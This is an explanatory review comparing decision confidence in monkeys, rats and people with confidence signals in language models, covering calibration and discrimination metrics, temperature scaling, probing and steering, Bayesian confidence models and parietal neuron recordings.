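# Decision confidence in the brain and internal uncertainty in language models

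## What confidence is and how it is measured in animals, people and language models

Decision confidence is an estimate of the probability that one's own choice or answer is correct. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly by asking people how sure they are. Neuroscientists later studied it in monkeys and rats, and recorded neurons in the parietal and orbitofrontal cortex whose activity predicts whether the animal has chosen correctly. In the past few years, machine-learning researchers have begun studying it in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. A language model has internal signals of how likely its answer is to be right, and it can also state its confidence in words or numbers when a user asks. The stated confidence can differ from the internal signals. The size of this difference matters to anyone relying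 on the stated confidence, as does whether the signals could be used to correct it.

Research on confidence in people and in language models has mostly developed separately. Steyvers and Peters (2025) compare the two in a short review, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. They note that some studies conclude that language models cannot recognise gaps in their own knowledge, while others conclude that models distinguish questions they can answer from those they cannot. They argue that part of this conflict arises because researchers measure different things and call them all "confidence". In a much longer survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find that "metacognition", the wider term for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, is also used loosely.

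### Confidence belongs to a choice

Confidence differs from uncertainty about the world. In *Metacognition and Confidence*, Fleming (2023) describes this as a difference in reference frame, where uncertainty about the tilt of a line concerns the line, while confidence concerns the observer's own judgement of it. For example, someone might have to decide whether a faint line leans clockwise or anticlockwise. After seeing it, their estimate of the angle could be a bell curve centred on 10 degrees clockwise, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. If they choose "clockwise", their confidence should be the share of the area under the curve on the clockwise side, about 0.98. If the curve were centred on 1 degree clockwise with the same width, their uncertainty about the angle would be the same, but their confidence in "clockwise" should be only about 0.58.

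Confidence also requires a choice. If a question has four possible answers, each answer has a probability of being correct, and confidence is the probability for the chosen answer.

Steyvers and Peters use "confidence" only for an overt expression of uncertainty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, use it for an internal estimate, whether or not it is expressed. The wider usage suits animals and models better, since the signals of interest in both are often unexpressed.

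Defining confidence as the probability of being correct leaves open how closely people's reports match that probability. The leading theory holds that they do follow it, but the evidence is mixed. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* cites behavioural studies for and against this theory and adds a new one against it. The definition also leaves open whether the estimate comes from the same signal that made the choice (a first-order account) or from a partly separate evaluation of the choice (a second-order account).

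### Getting at it from outside

Animals cannot fill in a rating scale, so experimenters reward them for acting on their confidence, for example by letting them opt out of a decision. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* draws on a task in which a monkey watches a patch of moving dots and reports their net direction with an eye movement. A correct choice earns a large drop of juice, while a wrong one brings no juice and a short timeout. On a random half of the trials, a third target appears before the response. Choosing it guarantees a smaller drop, so the monkey does best to take it when its chance of being right is low.

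How long an animal waits for a reward gives a finer measure of its confidence than whether it takes a sure reward. In the experiment of *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, rats judged the orientation of a noisy striped patch, chose one of two compartments with a nose poke, and then either waited for an uncertain reward or gave up and started a new trial. In *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals*, Kepecs and Mainen (2012) consider this kind of continuous wager, placed after the decision, the best measure available. One advantage is that every trial yields both a choice and a graded measure of confidence, because the rat chooses before it waits. A monkey that takes the sure drop never shows which direction it would have picked.

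People rate their confidence with a button or a scale after each decision. Similarly, a language model's stated confidence is the number or phrase it gives when asked how sure it is. Kumaran and colleagues, for instance, showed each model a question, the answer options and the model's own earlier answer, and had it pick one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range.

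A language model can opt out by abstaining, which means declining to answer or withholding an answer it has already formed. The same team added a fifth option, for declining, to questions with four possible answers, and told the models to choose it when no answer looked clearly correct. The parallel with the monkeys is loose. A monkey earns a sure drop of juice for opting out and can learn what that drop is worth, while the model gets only an instruction, so how readily it abstains may depend a good deal on the wording.

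Steyvers and Peters call a measure explicit when the model puts its confidence into words and implicit when a researcher infers it from the model's outputs or probabilities. They compare implicit measures to rats' waiting behavior, since both are indirect evidence of confidence, and hold that the true test for a model is an explicit measure. This is a demanding standard that rats can't meet, because they can't put their confidence into words. Steyvers and Peters also report that implicit measures based on token probabilities track accuracy more closely, question by question, than stated confidence does. The study they cite for this is from 2023, and several generations of models have come out since.

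### From a question to an answer probability

Following a language model through one answer shows what a token probability is. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (2026), an explainer for non-experts, mentions a Llama model that splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and refines it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called the multilayer perceptron processes the result. Both read from the vector and add their output to it instead of replacing it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream.

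After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a large matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. The product is a raw score for each token, its logit. A function known as the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit of token k and K is the number of tokens. The model either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then appends that token to the text and repeats this for the next token.

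For a multiple-choice question, a single pass is enough to measure confidence. Kumaran and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:" and read the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 4 at that point. The token with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is the answer-probability confidence. For example, if the four logits are 4, 2, 1 and 0, and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 65.7. The model therefore chooses option 1 with a confidence of 54.6 / 65.7 = 0.83. With only two options, confidence equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the chosen option's logit minus the other's. A difference of 0 gives 0.5 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

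Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because many different strings of tokens can express the same answer. Steyvers and Peters describe two methods. A researcher can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Alternatively, the researcher can let the model answer once, ask it whether that answer is true or false, and take the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. Steyvers and Peters class the second method as implicit because the model never states how sure it is, even though it judges an answer it has already produced.

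### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two different measures of how good confidence estimates are. Calibration is how closely confidence, expressed as a probability, matches the observed rate of correct answers. In an example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

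The usual score for calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m of the n answers fall in bin m. Zero is perfect.

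The usual score for discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance performance is 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average of (f − c)², where f is the confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the standard decomposition of the score as the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a term that grows as confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

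A confidence signal can have an ECE of zero and still not separate right answers from wrong ones. If six of ten answers are right and the signal gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, all ten fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero. But the AUROC is only 0.5, because right and wrong answers get the same confidence. People can show this pattern for sensible reasons. *Metacognition about the past and future* points out that someone who must rate their chances before each trial, in a task that does not change, does well to give their average success rate every time.

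Fleming and Lau give a hypothetical example of the reverse case. A person gets 60 percent of general-knowledge questions right, and reports confidence of 0.9 in each correct answer and 0.8 in each wrong one. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the calibration is very poor. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 for the correct answers and 0.8 for the wrong ones, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38.

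| Confidence in ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for each right answer, 0.8 for each wrong one | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1 |

The Brier scores are close, but the signal that gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one scores slightly worse than the constant 0.6. It is still far more useful, because anyone who noticed the pattern could make it perfect by relabelling 0.9 as 1 and 0.8 as 0, whereas no relabelling of a constant can separate right answers from wrong ones. A badly calibrated signal inside a model can therefore still be worth finding.

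ECE depends on the choice of bins. With two wide bins instead of ten, confidences of 0.8 and 0.9 fall into the same bin, and the same answers get an ECE of 0.26 instead of 0.38. AUROC depends on the task, and Fleming and Lau explain that the same person will seem better at judging their own answers when the questions are easier. A measure called meta-d′ corrects for this. Steyvers and Peters raise the same problem with a 2025 study by Cash and colleagues, which found that people and language models were about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones but did not control for how many each got right.

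Real figures fall between the extremes. In an example from Steyvers and Peters, the token probabilities of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, had an AUROC of 0.778 and an ECE of 0.115 on multiple-choice exam questions. A version of GPT-4.1 mini trained to state its confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.07 on trivia. The questions, the models and the kind of confidence all differ, so these figures give a sense of scale but can't be used to rank the two methods.

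### Temperature scaling

When a model's probabilities rank its answers well but are too high, a simple correction often helps. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that large image classifiers had become overconfident, and that temperature scaling, which has one adjustable number, corrected this surprisingly well on most of their datasets. The method divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in option 1 falls from 0.83 to 0.58. The options stay in the same order, so the model's answer doesn't change.

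Researchers choose T using a separate set of questions whose answers they know. Kumaran and colleagues picked the T with the lowest ECE on 1,000 factual questions and used a different 1,000 for their experiments. Researchers more often minimise the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, defend that choice partly on the ground that cross-entropy rewards honest probabilities. They also warn that the word "temperature" has another use, in which chatbot developers and users adjust the same quantity by hand to make text more or less varied rather than to calibrate the model.

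Language models often need the correction because of how companies train them. According to Mattei and Loureiro, models are somewhat well calibrated after pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict text, but later reinforcement learning and step-by-step written reasoning both make their calibration worse.

Kumaran and colleagues state that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged, but this is guaranteed only when there are two options. For example, the chosen answer might lead its only serious rival by 2 logits on one question, and lead three equal rivals by 3.4 logits each on another. At temperature T = 1 the confidences are 0.88 and 0.91, but at T = 2 they are 0.73 and 0.65, so the ranking reverses. The effect may be small in practice, but it is possible in a four-option test.

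### Reading and changing internal activity

Behaviour and output probabilities alone cannot show which internal signals carry confidence, or whether those signals affect behaviour. To find out, neuroscientists and language model researchers have to examine activity inside the brain or the model. Their methods are similar enough that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists them in parallel columns.

Observation comes first. A neuroscientist records the activity of neurons while an animal makes choices, then fits a decoder that predicts something from the activity, such as whether the choice was correct. The counterpart in a language model is a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on internal activity. A typical probe for correctness has the form

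P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a residual-stream vector, w and b are weights that the researcher fits to examples, and σ is the function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the residual stream as the most common place to apply a probe. Fitting one at every layer shows where in the model a piece of information is easiest to read.

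A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets out three conditions for a pattern of activity to count as representing something, and argues that ordinary probing provides evidence about only the first. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a case in which a model's internal representations were nearly perfect, yet interventions on them failed to correct its errors. The same problem arises in neuroscience, where a neuron's activity can vary with confidence without influencing what the animal does next.

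Researchers have to intervene to close the gap. Neuroscientists can damage or silence a brain region and see which behaviour suffers. In a model, researchers can do the same through ablation, which means replacing a chosen set of activations and checking how the output changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the usual replacements, which include zeros, the average activation over many inputs, and the activation from another input. In both brains and models, the result can mislead because a function spread over many units may survive the loss of a few.

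Neuroscientists can also stimulate neurons with electric current, or with light if they have made the cells sensitive to it. The nearest equivalent in language models is steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. Researchers usually build the vector from a contrast, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) explains. They average the activations in one condition, such as questions the model answered with high confidence, and subtract the average for the opposite condition. They then add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model runs.

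Patching is more exact. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in a controlled way, copies activations from the first run into the same place in the second, and checks whether the second run's output shifts toward the first's. If it does, the activations at that place carry something the output depends on. Neuroscience has no close equivalent, because nobody can copy the state of a monkey's cortex from one trial into another.

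That difference limits how far the two fields can be compared. A researcher who has a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can record every activation and rerun exactly the same input with one thing changed. A neuroscientist can record only a small sample of an animal's neurons and has to compare averages over many trials, because no trial can be repeated exactly. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) notes that it is also awkward to stimulate neurons while recording them, since the light used for stimulation can interfere with the light used for imaging. The language model researcher's advantage is smaller when a model's owner keeps the weights private. Kumaran and colleagues could get answer probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o through its public interface, but for steering they used Gemma 3 27B, whose weights Google has published.

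## How evidence for a choice becomes a probability of being correct

Someone judging a faint stimulus must rely on a noisy internal response to it, so the same stimulus can look a little different each time. Statistical decision confidence is a theory of how an observer could use this response both to make a choice and to work out the probability that the choice is correct. Kepecs and Mainen argued for this kind of computational approach because it lets researchers study confidence in animals as well as in people. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016) then proved several of the theory's consequences in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*.

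### The basic calculation

Suppose a monkey has to judge whether a patch of dots is moving left or right. Let Δ be the strength of the motion, positive for rightward and negative for leftward, and let ε be the noise that the monkey's brain adds to it. The decision variable is

d = Δ + ε

The monkey chooses rightward if d is above zero and leftward if d is below zero. Its confidence is P(correct | d), the probability that this choice is correct given d. Leftward motion rarely produces a large positive d, so confidence rises with |d|, the distance of d from zero.

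In the simplest case, Δ is either +1 or −1, equally often, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If d is 0.5, the monkey chooses right. The height of the bell curve at that value is proportional to exp(−(0.5 − 1)²/2) = 0.88 for rightward motion, and to exp(−(0.5 + 1)²/2) = 0.32 for leftward motion. The probability that the motion really was rightward is therefore 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.32) = 0.73. In general the ratio of the two heights is exp(2d), which gives

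P(correct | d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|d|))

Confidence is 0.5 when d is zero, 0.73 when |d| is 0.5 and 0.98 when |d| is 2. A language model's answer probability for two options has the same form, with the logit difference in place of 2|d|.

Most experiments mix strong and weak stimuli at random, so the observer does not know the stimulus strength on a given trial. If every strength over a wide range is equally likely, confidence becomes Φ(|d|), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below |d|. It still rises with |d|, from 0.69 at |d| = 0.5 to 0.98 at |d| = 2.

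### Four signatures

In a behavioural experiment, the experimenter can observe the stimulus strength, the choice, whether it was correct, and some report or sign of confidence, but cannot observe d directly. Hangya and colleagues derived four "signatures of confidence", which are relations among these observable quantities.

If confidence is defined as the probability that a choice is correct given the internal response, it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that accuracy equals confidence at every level. To prove this, Hangya and colleagues group every combination of internal response and choice that has the same confidence c. Each combination is correct with probability c by definition, so the accuracy of the whole group is also c. The proof holds for any noise distribution and any rule for choosing.

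Confidence should also predict accuracy among stimuli of equal strength, because noise makes some of them look clearer than others. The observer's confidence reflects this difference even though the experimenter cannot see it. In the example with Δ = ±1, every stimulus is equally strong, but choices at |d| = 2 are correct 98 percent of the time and choices at |d| = 0.5 only 73 percent.

The next signature is that average confidence should be 0.75 for stimuli that favour neither option, even though accuracy for these is 50 percent. When Δ = 0, d is all noise, so by a standard result in probability, Φ(d) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Confidence is the larger of Φ(d) and 1 − Φ(d), so it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and its average is 0.75. This result requires symmetric noise and a wide, even spread of stimulus strengths.

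The fourth signature is the folded-X pattern, in which average confidence rises with stimulus strength on correct trials and falls on errors. If φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, the average |d| is Δ + φ(Δ)/Φ(Δ) on correct trials and φ(Δ)/Φ(−Δ) − Δ on errors. The table gives these averages for noise with a standard deviation of 1, along with the average confidence of an observer who considers all strengths equally likely.

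| Strength Δ | Share of errors | Mean \|d\|, correct | Mean \|d\|, errors | Mean confidence, correct | Mean confidence, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

When the choice is wrong, confidence falls as the stimulus gets stronger, because it takes more extreme noise to cause an error. When Δ is 0.5, any noise below −0.5 produces an error, and the noise often goes well past that point. When Δ is 2, the noise has to fall below −2, which is rare. The bell curve drops so steeply there that noise below −2 seldom goes much further, so d usually ends up just below zero and confidence is low.

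The observer in the table also shows the hard-easy effect, an old finding in psychology that people appear overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. At Δ = 0, average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 50 percent, while at Δ = 2, average confidence over all trials is 0.93 and accuracy is 98 percent. Yet this observer is perfectly calibrated. The mismatch appears only because the experimenter has sorted the trials by strength, which the observer doesn't know. Hangya and colleagues therefore warn against treating the effect as proof that people judge their own accuracy badly.

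Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016), in *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, looked for the four signatures in people. Five volunteers heard a stream of clicks in each ear, chose the faster stream and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, over 22,427 trials. The click rates ranged from 50 a second in both ears to 65 in one and 35 in the other. Another 27 people judged which of two countries had the larger population, without feedback, and the ratio of the two populations served as the strength of the evidence. Both tasks produced the folded X, and in both, ratings for uninformative evidence averaged near the middle of the scale. These averages only weakly support the figure of 0.75, because Sanders and colleagues asked for ratings, not probabilities, and matched the model's probabilities to the ratings according to how often each person used each rating.

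The folded X does not always appear. Sanders and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which people reported their choice and their confidence with a single eye movement. On errors, some people's confidence fell as the stimulus became stronger, while others' stayed level or rose. Sanders and colleagues suspect that evidence was still arriving while people in the second group formed their reports.

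### Probability or raw evidence

Adler and Ma showed in 2018 that the folded X and the average of 0.75 are neither necessary nor sufficient for Bayesian confidence, which is the probability of being correct calculated with Bayes' rule.

The table shows why the folded X is not sufficient. Mean |d| has the same pattern as mean confidence, so an observer who reported |d|, or any other quantity that rises with it, would also produce a folded X without knowing how |d| relates to accuracy.

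A fall in confidence on errors as the evidence gets stronger is not necessary either, because some Bayesian observers don't show it. If the experimenter groups the trials by strength, so that the observer knows Δ in advance, confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−2Δ|d|)), and its average on errors rises from 0.64 at Δ = 0.5 to 0.75 at Δ = 2. Hangya and colleagues recognise this exception and restrict their proof to experiments that mix the strengths.

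Another exception arises when the categories overlap. In one example, lines from category A tilt 4 degrees anticlockwise on average and lines from category B tilt 4 degrees clockwise, both with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. An observer who clearly sees a line tilted 10 degrees clockwise should answer B with a confidence of 0.96, and will be wrong 4 percent of the time. At 2 degrees, confidence should be only 0.65. The observer's confidence in wrong answers therefore rises with the tilt, just as it does for correct ones.

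Confidence depends on whether people correct the evidence for its reliability. With Δ = ±1 and noise of standard deviation σ, Bayesian confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−2|d|/σ²)). A |d| of 2 gives 0.98 when σ is 1, but only 0.73 when σ is 2. Someone who relied on |d| alone would be equally confident in both cases. *Confidence and metacognition* (Miyoshi, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a common approach in psychology that bases confidence on |d|, the distance of d from the choice boundary.

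To separate the two views, an experiment has to vary the reliability of the stimulus from trial to trial as well as its strength, for example by changing how blurred it is. Suppose Δ is always +1 or −1, σ switches at random between 1 and 2, and the observer can tell which σ applies. Accuracy is 84 percent on the clear trials and 69 percent on the noisy ones, and a Bayesian observer's average confidence is 0.84 and 0.69. But the average |d| rises from 1.17 on the clear trials to 1.79 on the noisy ones, because extra noise makes large positive and negative values of d more common. Someone who relied on raw evidence would therefore be more confident on the noisy trials, despite being less accurate. Results from real stimuli are harder to interpret because blurring an image can weaken the signal as well as add noise, so researchers usually fit both models to all of a person's ratings and compare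 the fits.

Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, ran experiments of this kind and found that people allow for the reliability of what they see, but that simple rules of thumb describe their confidence ratings better than Bayes' rule does. They argue that the experiment of Sanders and colleagues could not have settled the matter.

Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, considered a different rule of thumb. In their task, a target appears in one of two intervals, and the observer says which. In one of their models, the observer bases the choice on the difference between the two sensory signals, but bases confidence only on the signal from the chosen interval. Signals of 3 and 1 would then give less confidence than signals of 5 and 3, although the difference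 is the same. Adler and Ma read the paper's results as further evidence for rules of thumb, but note that the stimuli covered only a small range, where the models may have made similar predictions.

More recent work better supports the idea that confidence is rational. In *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* (2025), people located sounds or judged their pitch and then bet on their answers. Their bets closely followed the uncertainty of a computer model built to do the same tasks. The answers were estimates on a continuous scale, not choices between two options. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) used deep neural networks that work directly on naturalistic stimuli and found that several apparent flaws in human confidence make sense for an observer adapted to the statistics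 of ordinary sensory input.

A good rule of thumb may also be hard to distinguish from Bayes' rule. *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* (2024) tests a simplified formula on data from 100 simulated participants. The formula's output correlated at 0.99 with the true probability of being correct and reproduced the folded X. The same pattern appears in recordings from rat orbitofrontal cortex, and Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) look for it in language models in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. In each case, finding the pattern is good evidence that a signal follows the decision variable, but weaker evidence that the signal is a probability.

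### One internal variable or two

In the account so far, called the first-order account, the same variable determines both the choice and the confidence in it. Confidence in a choice between two equally likely options can therefore never fall below 0.5, so a first-order observer can be unsure of a choice but can never conclude that it was probably wrong. This is because if d had favoured left, the monkey would have chosen left.

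People do conclude that they chose wrongly, often right after pressing the wrong button. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares two explanations of how they recognize the error.

One possibility is that evidence keeps coming in after the choice. A standard model of decisions over time also suggests this. In that model, evidence accumulates until it reaches a fixed threshold. As Miyoshi and colleagues explain, the total is then the same at every choice, so confidence can vary only if more evidence comes in afterwards. Suppose the decision variable was 0.5 when the monkey chose "right", giving a confidence of 0.73. If the next sample of the motion is −1.5, the total becomes −1, and confidence in "right" falls to 1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 0.12. The monkey now has good reason to think it was wrong, but only because it received new evidence.

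The other explanation is a second-order account, in which the brain holds two internal variables at once. One of them, X_act, settles the choice. The other, X_conf, serves to evaluate it. Both respond to the same stimulus, each with its own amount of noise, and a correlation ρ measures how much of that noise they share. The part of the brain that judges confidence knows X_conf and the choice, but does not see X_act. It has to infer from them how likely the choice is to be right, much as one person might judge another's answer. If s is the true direction of motion and a is the action taken, the calculation is

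P(s | X_conf, a) ∝ P(s | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, s)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose a monkey chose right when X_conf was −1, with Δ = ±1, both noise levels equal to 1 and ρ = 0.6. Based on X_conf alone, the probability of rightward motion is 0.119. Given that X_conf was −1, X_act would have an average of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 if the motion was rightward, so the chance of a rightward choice would be 0.401. If the motion was leftward, the average would be −1 and the chance 0.106. Multiplying the probability of each direction by the chance of a rightward choice gives 0.119 × 0.401 = 0.048 for rightward motion and 0.881 × 0.106 = 0.093 for leftward. Confidence in the choice is therefore 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.093) = 0.34. The monkey can conclude that it was probably wrong without receiving any new evidence after the choice.

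This works only if X_conf contains information about the stimulus that X_act lacks. If X_conf were only a noisy copy of X_act, a negative X_conf after a rightward choice would have to come from noise added in copying, since X_act was positive. Confidence would then fall towards 0.5 but never below it. The same limit applies when the two variables are identical, which is the first-order case. In simulations, Fleming and Daw found that the model detects most errors when X_conf is precise, and that detection falls to zero as X_conf and X_act become identical.

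Fleming and Daw suggest that the brain might have useful evidence but not use it in the choice because the two variables could be in separate pathways, or because the evidence behind confidence may not be available to the circuits that produce the action. They acknowledge that this separation need not hold in every task.

The second-order account also predicts that an observer's own action should affect confidence. In the example above, an X_conf of zero would carry no information about the direction, but the monkey's confidence would still be 0.69, because its choices are usually right and so the choice is a clue to the direction. For the same reason, people should be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones when they rate their confidence after choosing than before. Siedlecka and colleagues found this when they asked people to judge whether a word was the solution to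 an anagram. Extra time to think could also explain that result, but it is harder to explain another experiment that Fleming and Daw cite in this way. Researchers applied single magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. When the pulse conflicted with the action a person took, confidence in correct answers fell, but accuracy did not change.

The folded X does not distinguish these accounts, because Fleming and Daw obtained it from all of them. If a researcher could plot confidence against the internal variable itself, the plots would differ. A first-order observer's confidence would rise steadily with |d|, following the same curve for correct choices and errors. A second-order observer would show two curves, because a strongly negative X_conf supports a leftward choice and counts against a rightward one.

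## The signal that makes the choice: parietal neurons and answer probabilities

In the moving-dots task, a monkey reports the direction of motion by looking at one of two targets. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, contains neurons that fire while an animal plans such an eye movement. Each neuron responds to plans to look at one part of the visual field, called its response field. When the target for rightward motion is in that field, the neuron's firing rate rises as evidence for rightward motion accumulates and falls as evidence for leftward motion accumulates. Neuroscientists had therefore treated this firing as a decision variable. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, tested whether the firing also represents the monkey's confidence in its choice.

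### Parietal activity before a sure bet

Two rhesus monkeys watched the dots for between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds and then waited more than a second for the signal to respond. On half the trials, the "sure target" appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Choosing it gave the monkey about 80 percent as much juice as a correct answer. While the monkeys were watching the dots, they could not know whether the sure target would appear, so they had to judge the direction on every trial.

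The monkeys took the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on equally difficult trials where it never appeared. Learning to avoid trials that looked difficult could explain the first result but not the second, so the monkeys must have relied on something that varied among trials of the same difficulty. In some sessions, the computer replayed the same sequence of dots on many trials, and the monkeys were still more accurate when they turned down the sure target than when it wasn't offered, so on those trials the useful variation must have come from inside the brain.

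Kiani and Shadlen recorded 70 LIP neurons, each with one of the two direction targets in its response field. Firing rose before the monkey chose that target, fell before it chose the opposite one, and stayed in between before it chose the sure target. The difference was already present in the 0.2 seconds before the sure target appeared, when the monkey did not yet know that it could opt out.

But an intermediate average could arise in two ways. If a neuron fires 60 times a second before one direction choice and 20 times before the other, an average of 40 before sure bets could mean that it fired at about 40 on each of those trials. Or the monkey could have settled firmly on one direction or the other every time, with the neuron firing at 60 on half the trials and at 20 on the rest. In that case, the firing rates before sure bets would be as spread out as the rates before the two direction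 choices pooled together. Kiani and Shadlen found that the rates before sure bets were significantly less spread out, which suggests that the neurons were in an intermediate state.

A neuron's firing also predicted individual wagers. The further its rate on a trial was from its average, in either direction, the less likely the monkey was to take the sure target. The effect was small, as expected for one cell among many. It remained after Kiani and Shadlen subtracted the average response to each motion strength and direction, and it also appeared on trials with identical dots. Differences in difficulty that influence both firing and wagers therefore cannot explain the effect.

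The monkeys might instead have treated the task as a choice among three targets and begun planning a movement to the sure target early. To check this, Kiani and Shadlen recorded another 19 neurons with the sure target's location in their response fields. Before the sure target appeared, these neurons' activity did not predict whether the monkey would choose it. The neurons that represented the two directions carried the information about the coming wager, as a first-order account would predict.

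### Elapsed time and the monkeys' wagers

Confidence depends on both the accumulated evidence and the time taken to gather it. Weak motion takes longer than strong motion to build up a large total, and noise contributes more to the result. The same total is therefore a better sign of a correct choice when it is reached early.

*Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* gives a formula for this. In its model, the monkey receives a series of noisy samples of the motion and does not know how strong the motion is on a given trial. It has only a rough expectation, a bell curve centred on zero. If that curve and the noise in each sample both have a standard deviation of 1, and V is the sum of t samples, then

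confidence = Φ(|V| / √(t + 1))

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A total of 3 after three samples gives Φ(1.5), or 0.93. The same total after fifteen samples gives only Φ(0.75), or 0.77. If every stimulus had the same known strength, the time would make no difference, and the total would be enough.

Kiani and Shadlen used a similar model, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold or the dots disappear. The monkey chooses the sure target if the accumulated evidence and the elapsed time imply too low a chance of being right. They fitted three parameters to how often the monkeys chose the sure target and to their accuracy when it wasn't offered. The model then predicted the monkeys' accuracy when they turned down the sure target, accounting for 95 percent of the variation across motion strengths and durations.

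The model with incomplete knowledge passes a stricter version of this test. It was fitted only to accuracy on trials without a sure target, and this fit determined its predicted confidence for every strength and duration. The only addition was one number for each monkey, the confidence below which it would opt out. With no further adjustment, the model accounted for 90 percent of the variation in one monkey's accuracy on trials where it declined the sure target, and 81 percent in the other's. The model can therefore explain the monkeys' wagers without a separate mechanism for confidence, though its successful fit does not rule one out.

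The fitted thresholds were 0.63 and 0.59. A monkey maximizing its juice would take a sure drop four fifths the size of the risky one whenever its confidence was below 0.8. These monkeys gambled more often than that. They may have valued the larger drop disproportionately or overestimated their chances. The fit cannot separate these explanations because the model is built on the assumption that a monkey's confidence matches its accuracy on average.

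### Accuracy information at the moment of choice

In Kiani and Shadlen's experiment, the computer set how long the monkeys watched. When monkeys can answer as soon as they are ready, a fixed threshold is a problem for the theory because it makes the total evidence the same at every choice. LIP recordings seem to match this. The neurons' average firing reaches the same level about a tenth of a second before the eyes move to the target in the neurons' response fields, whether the motion was strong or weak and the decision fast or slow.

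The usual solution is to treat the decision as a race between two accumulators, one for each direction. The winner is always at the threshold when the decision is made, so confidence depends on how far behind the loser is. Neurons for the losing target should therefore predict accuracy better than neurons for the winning one.

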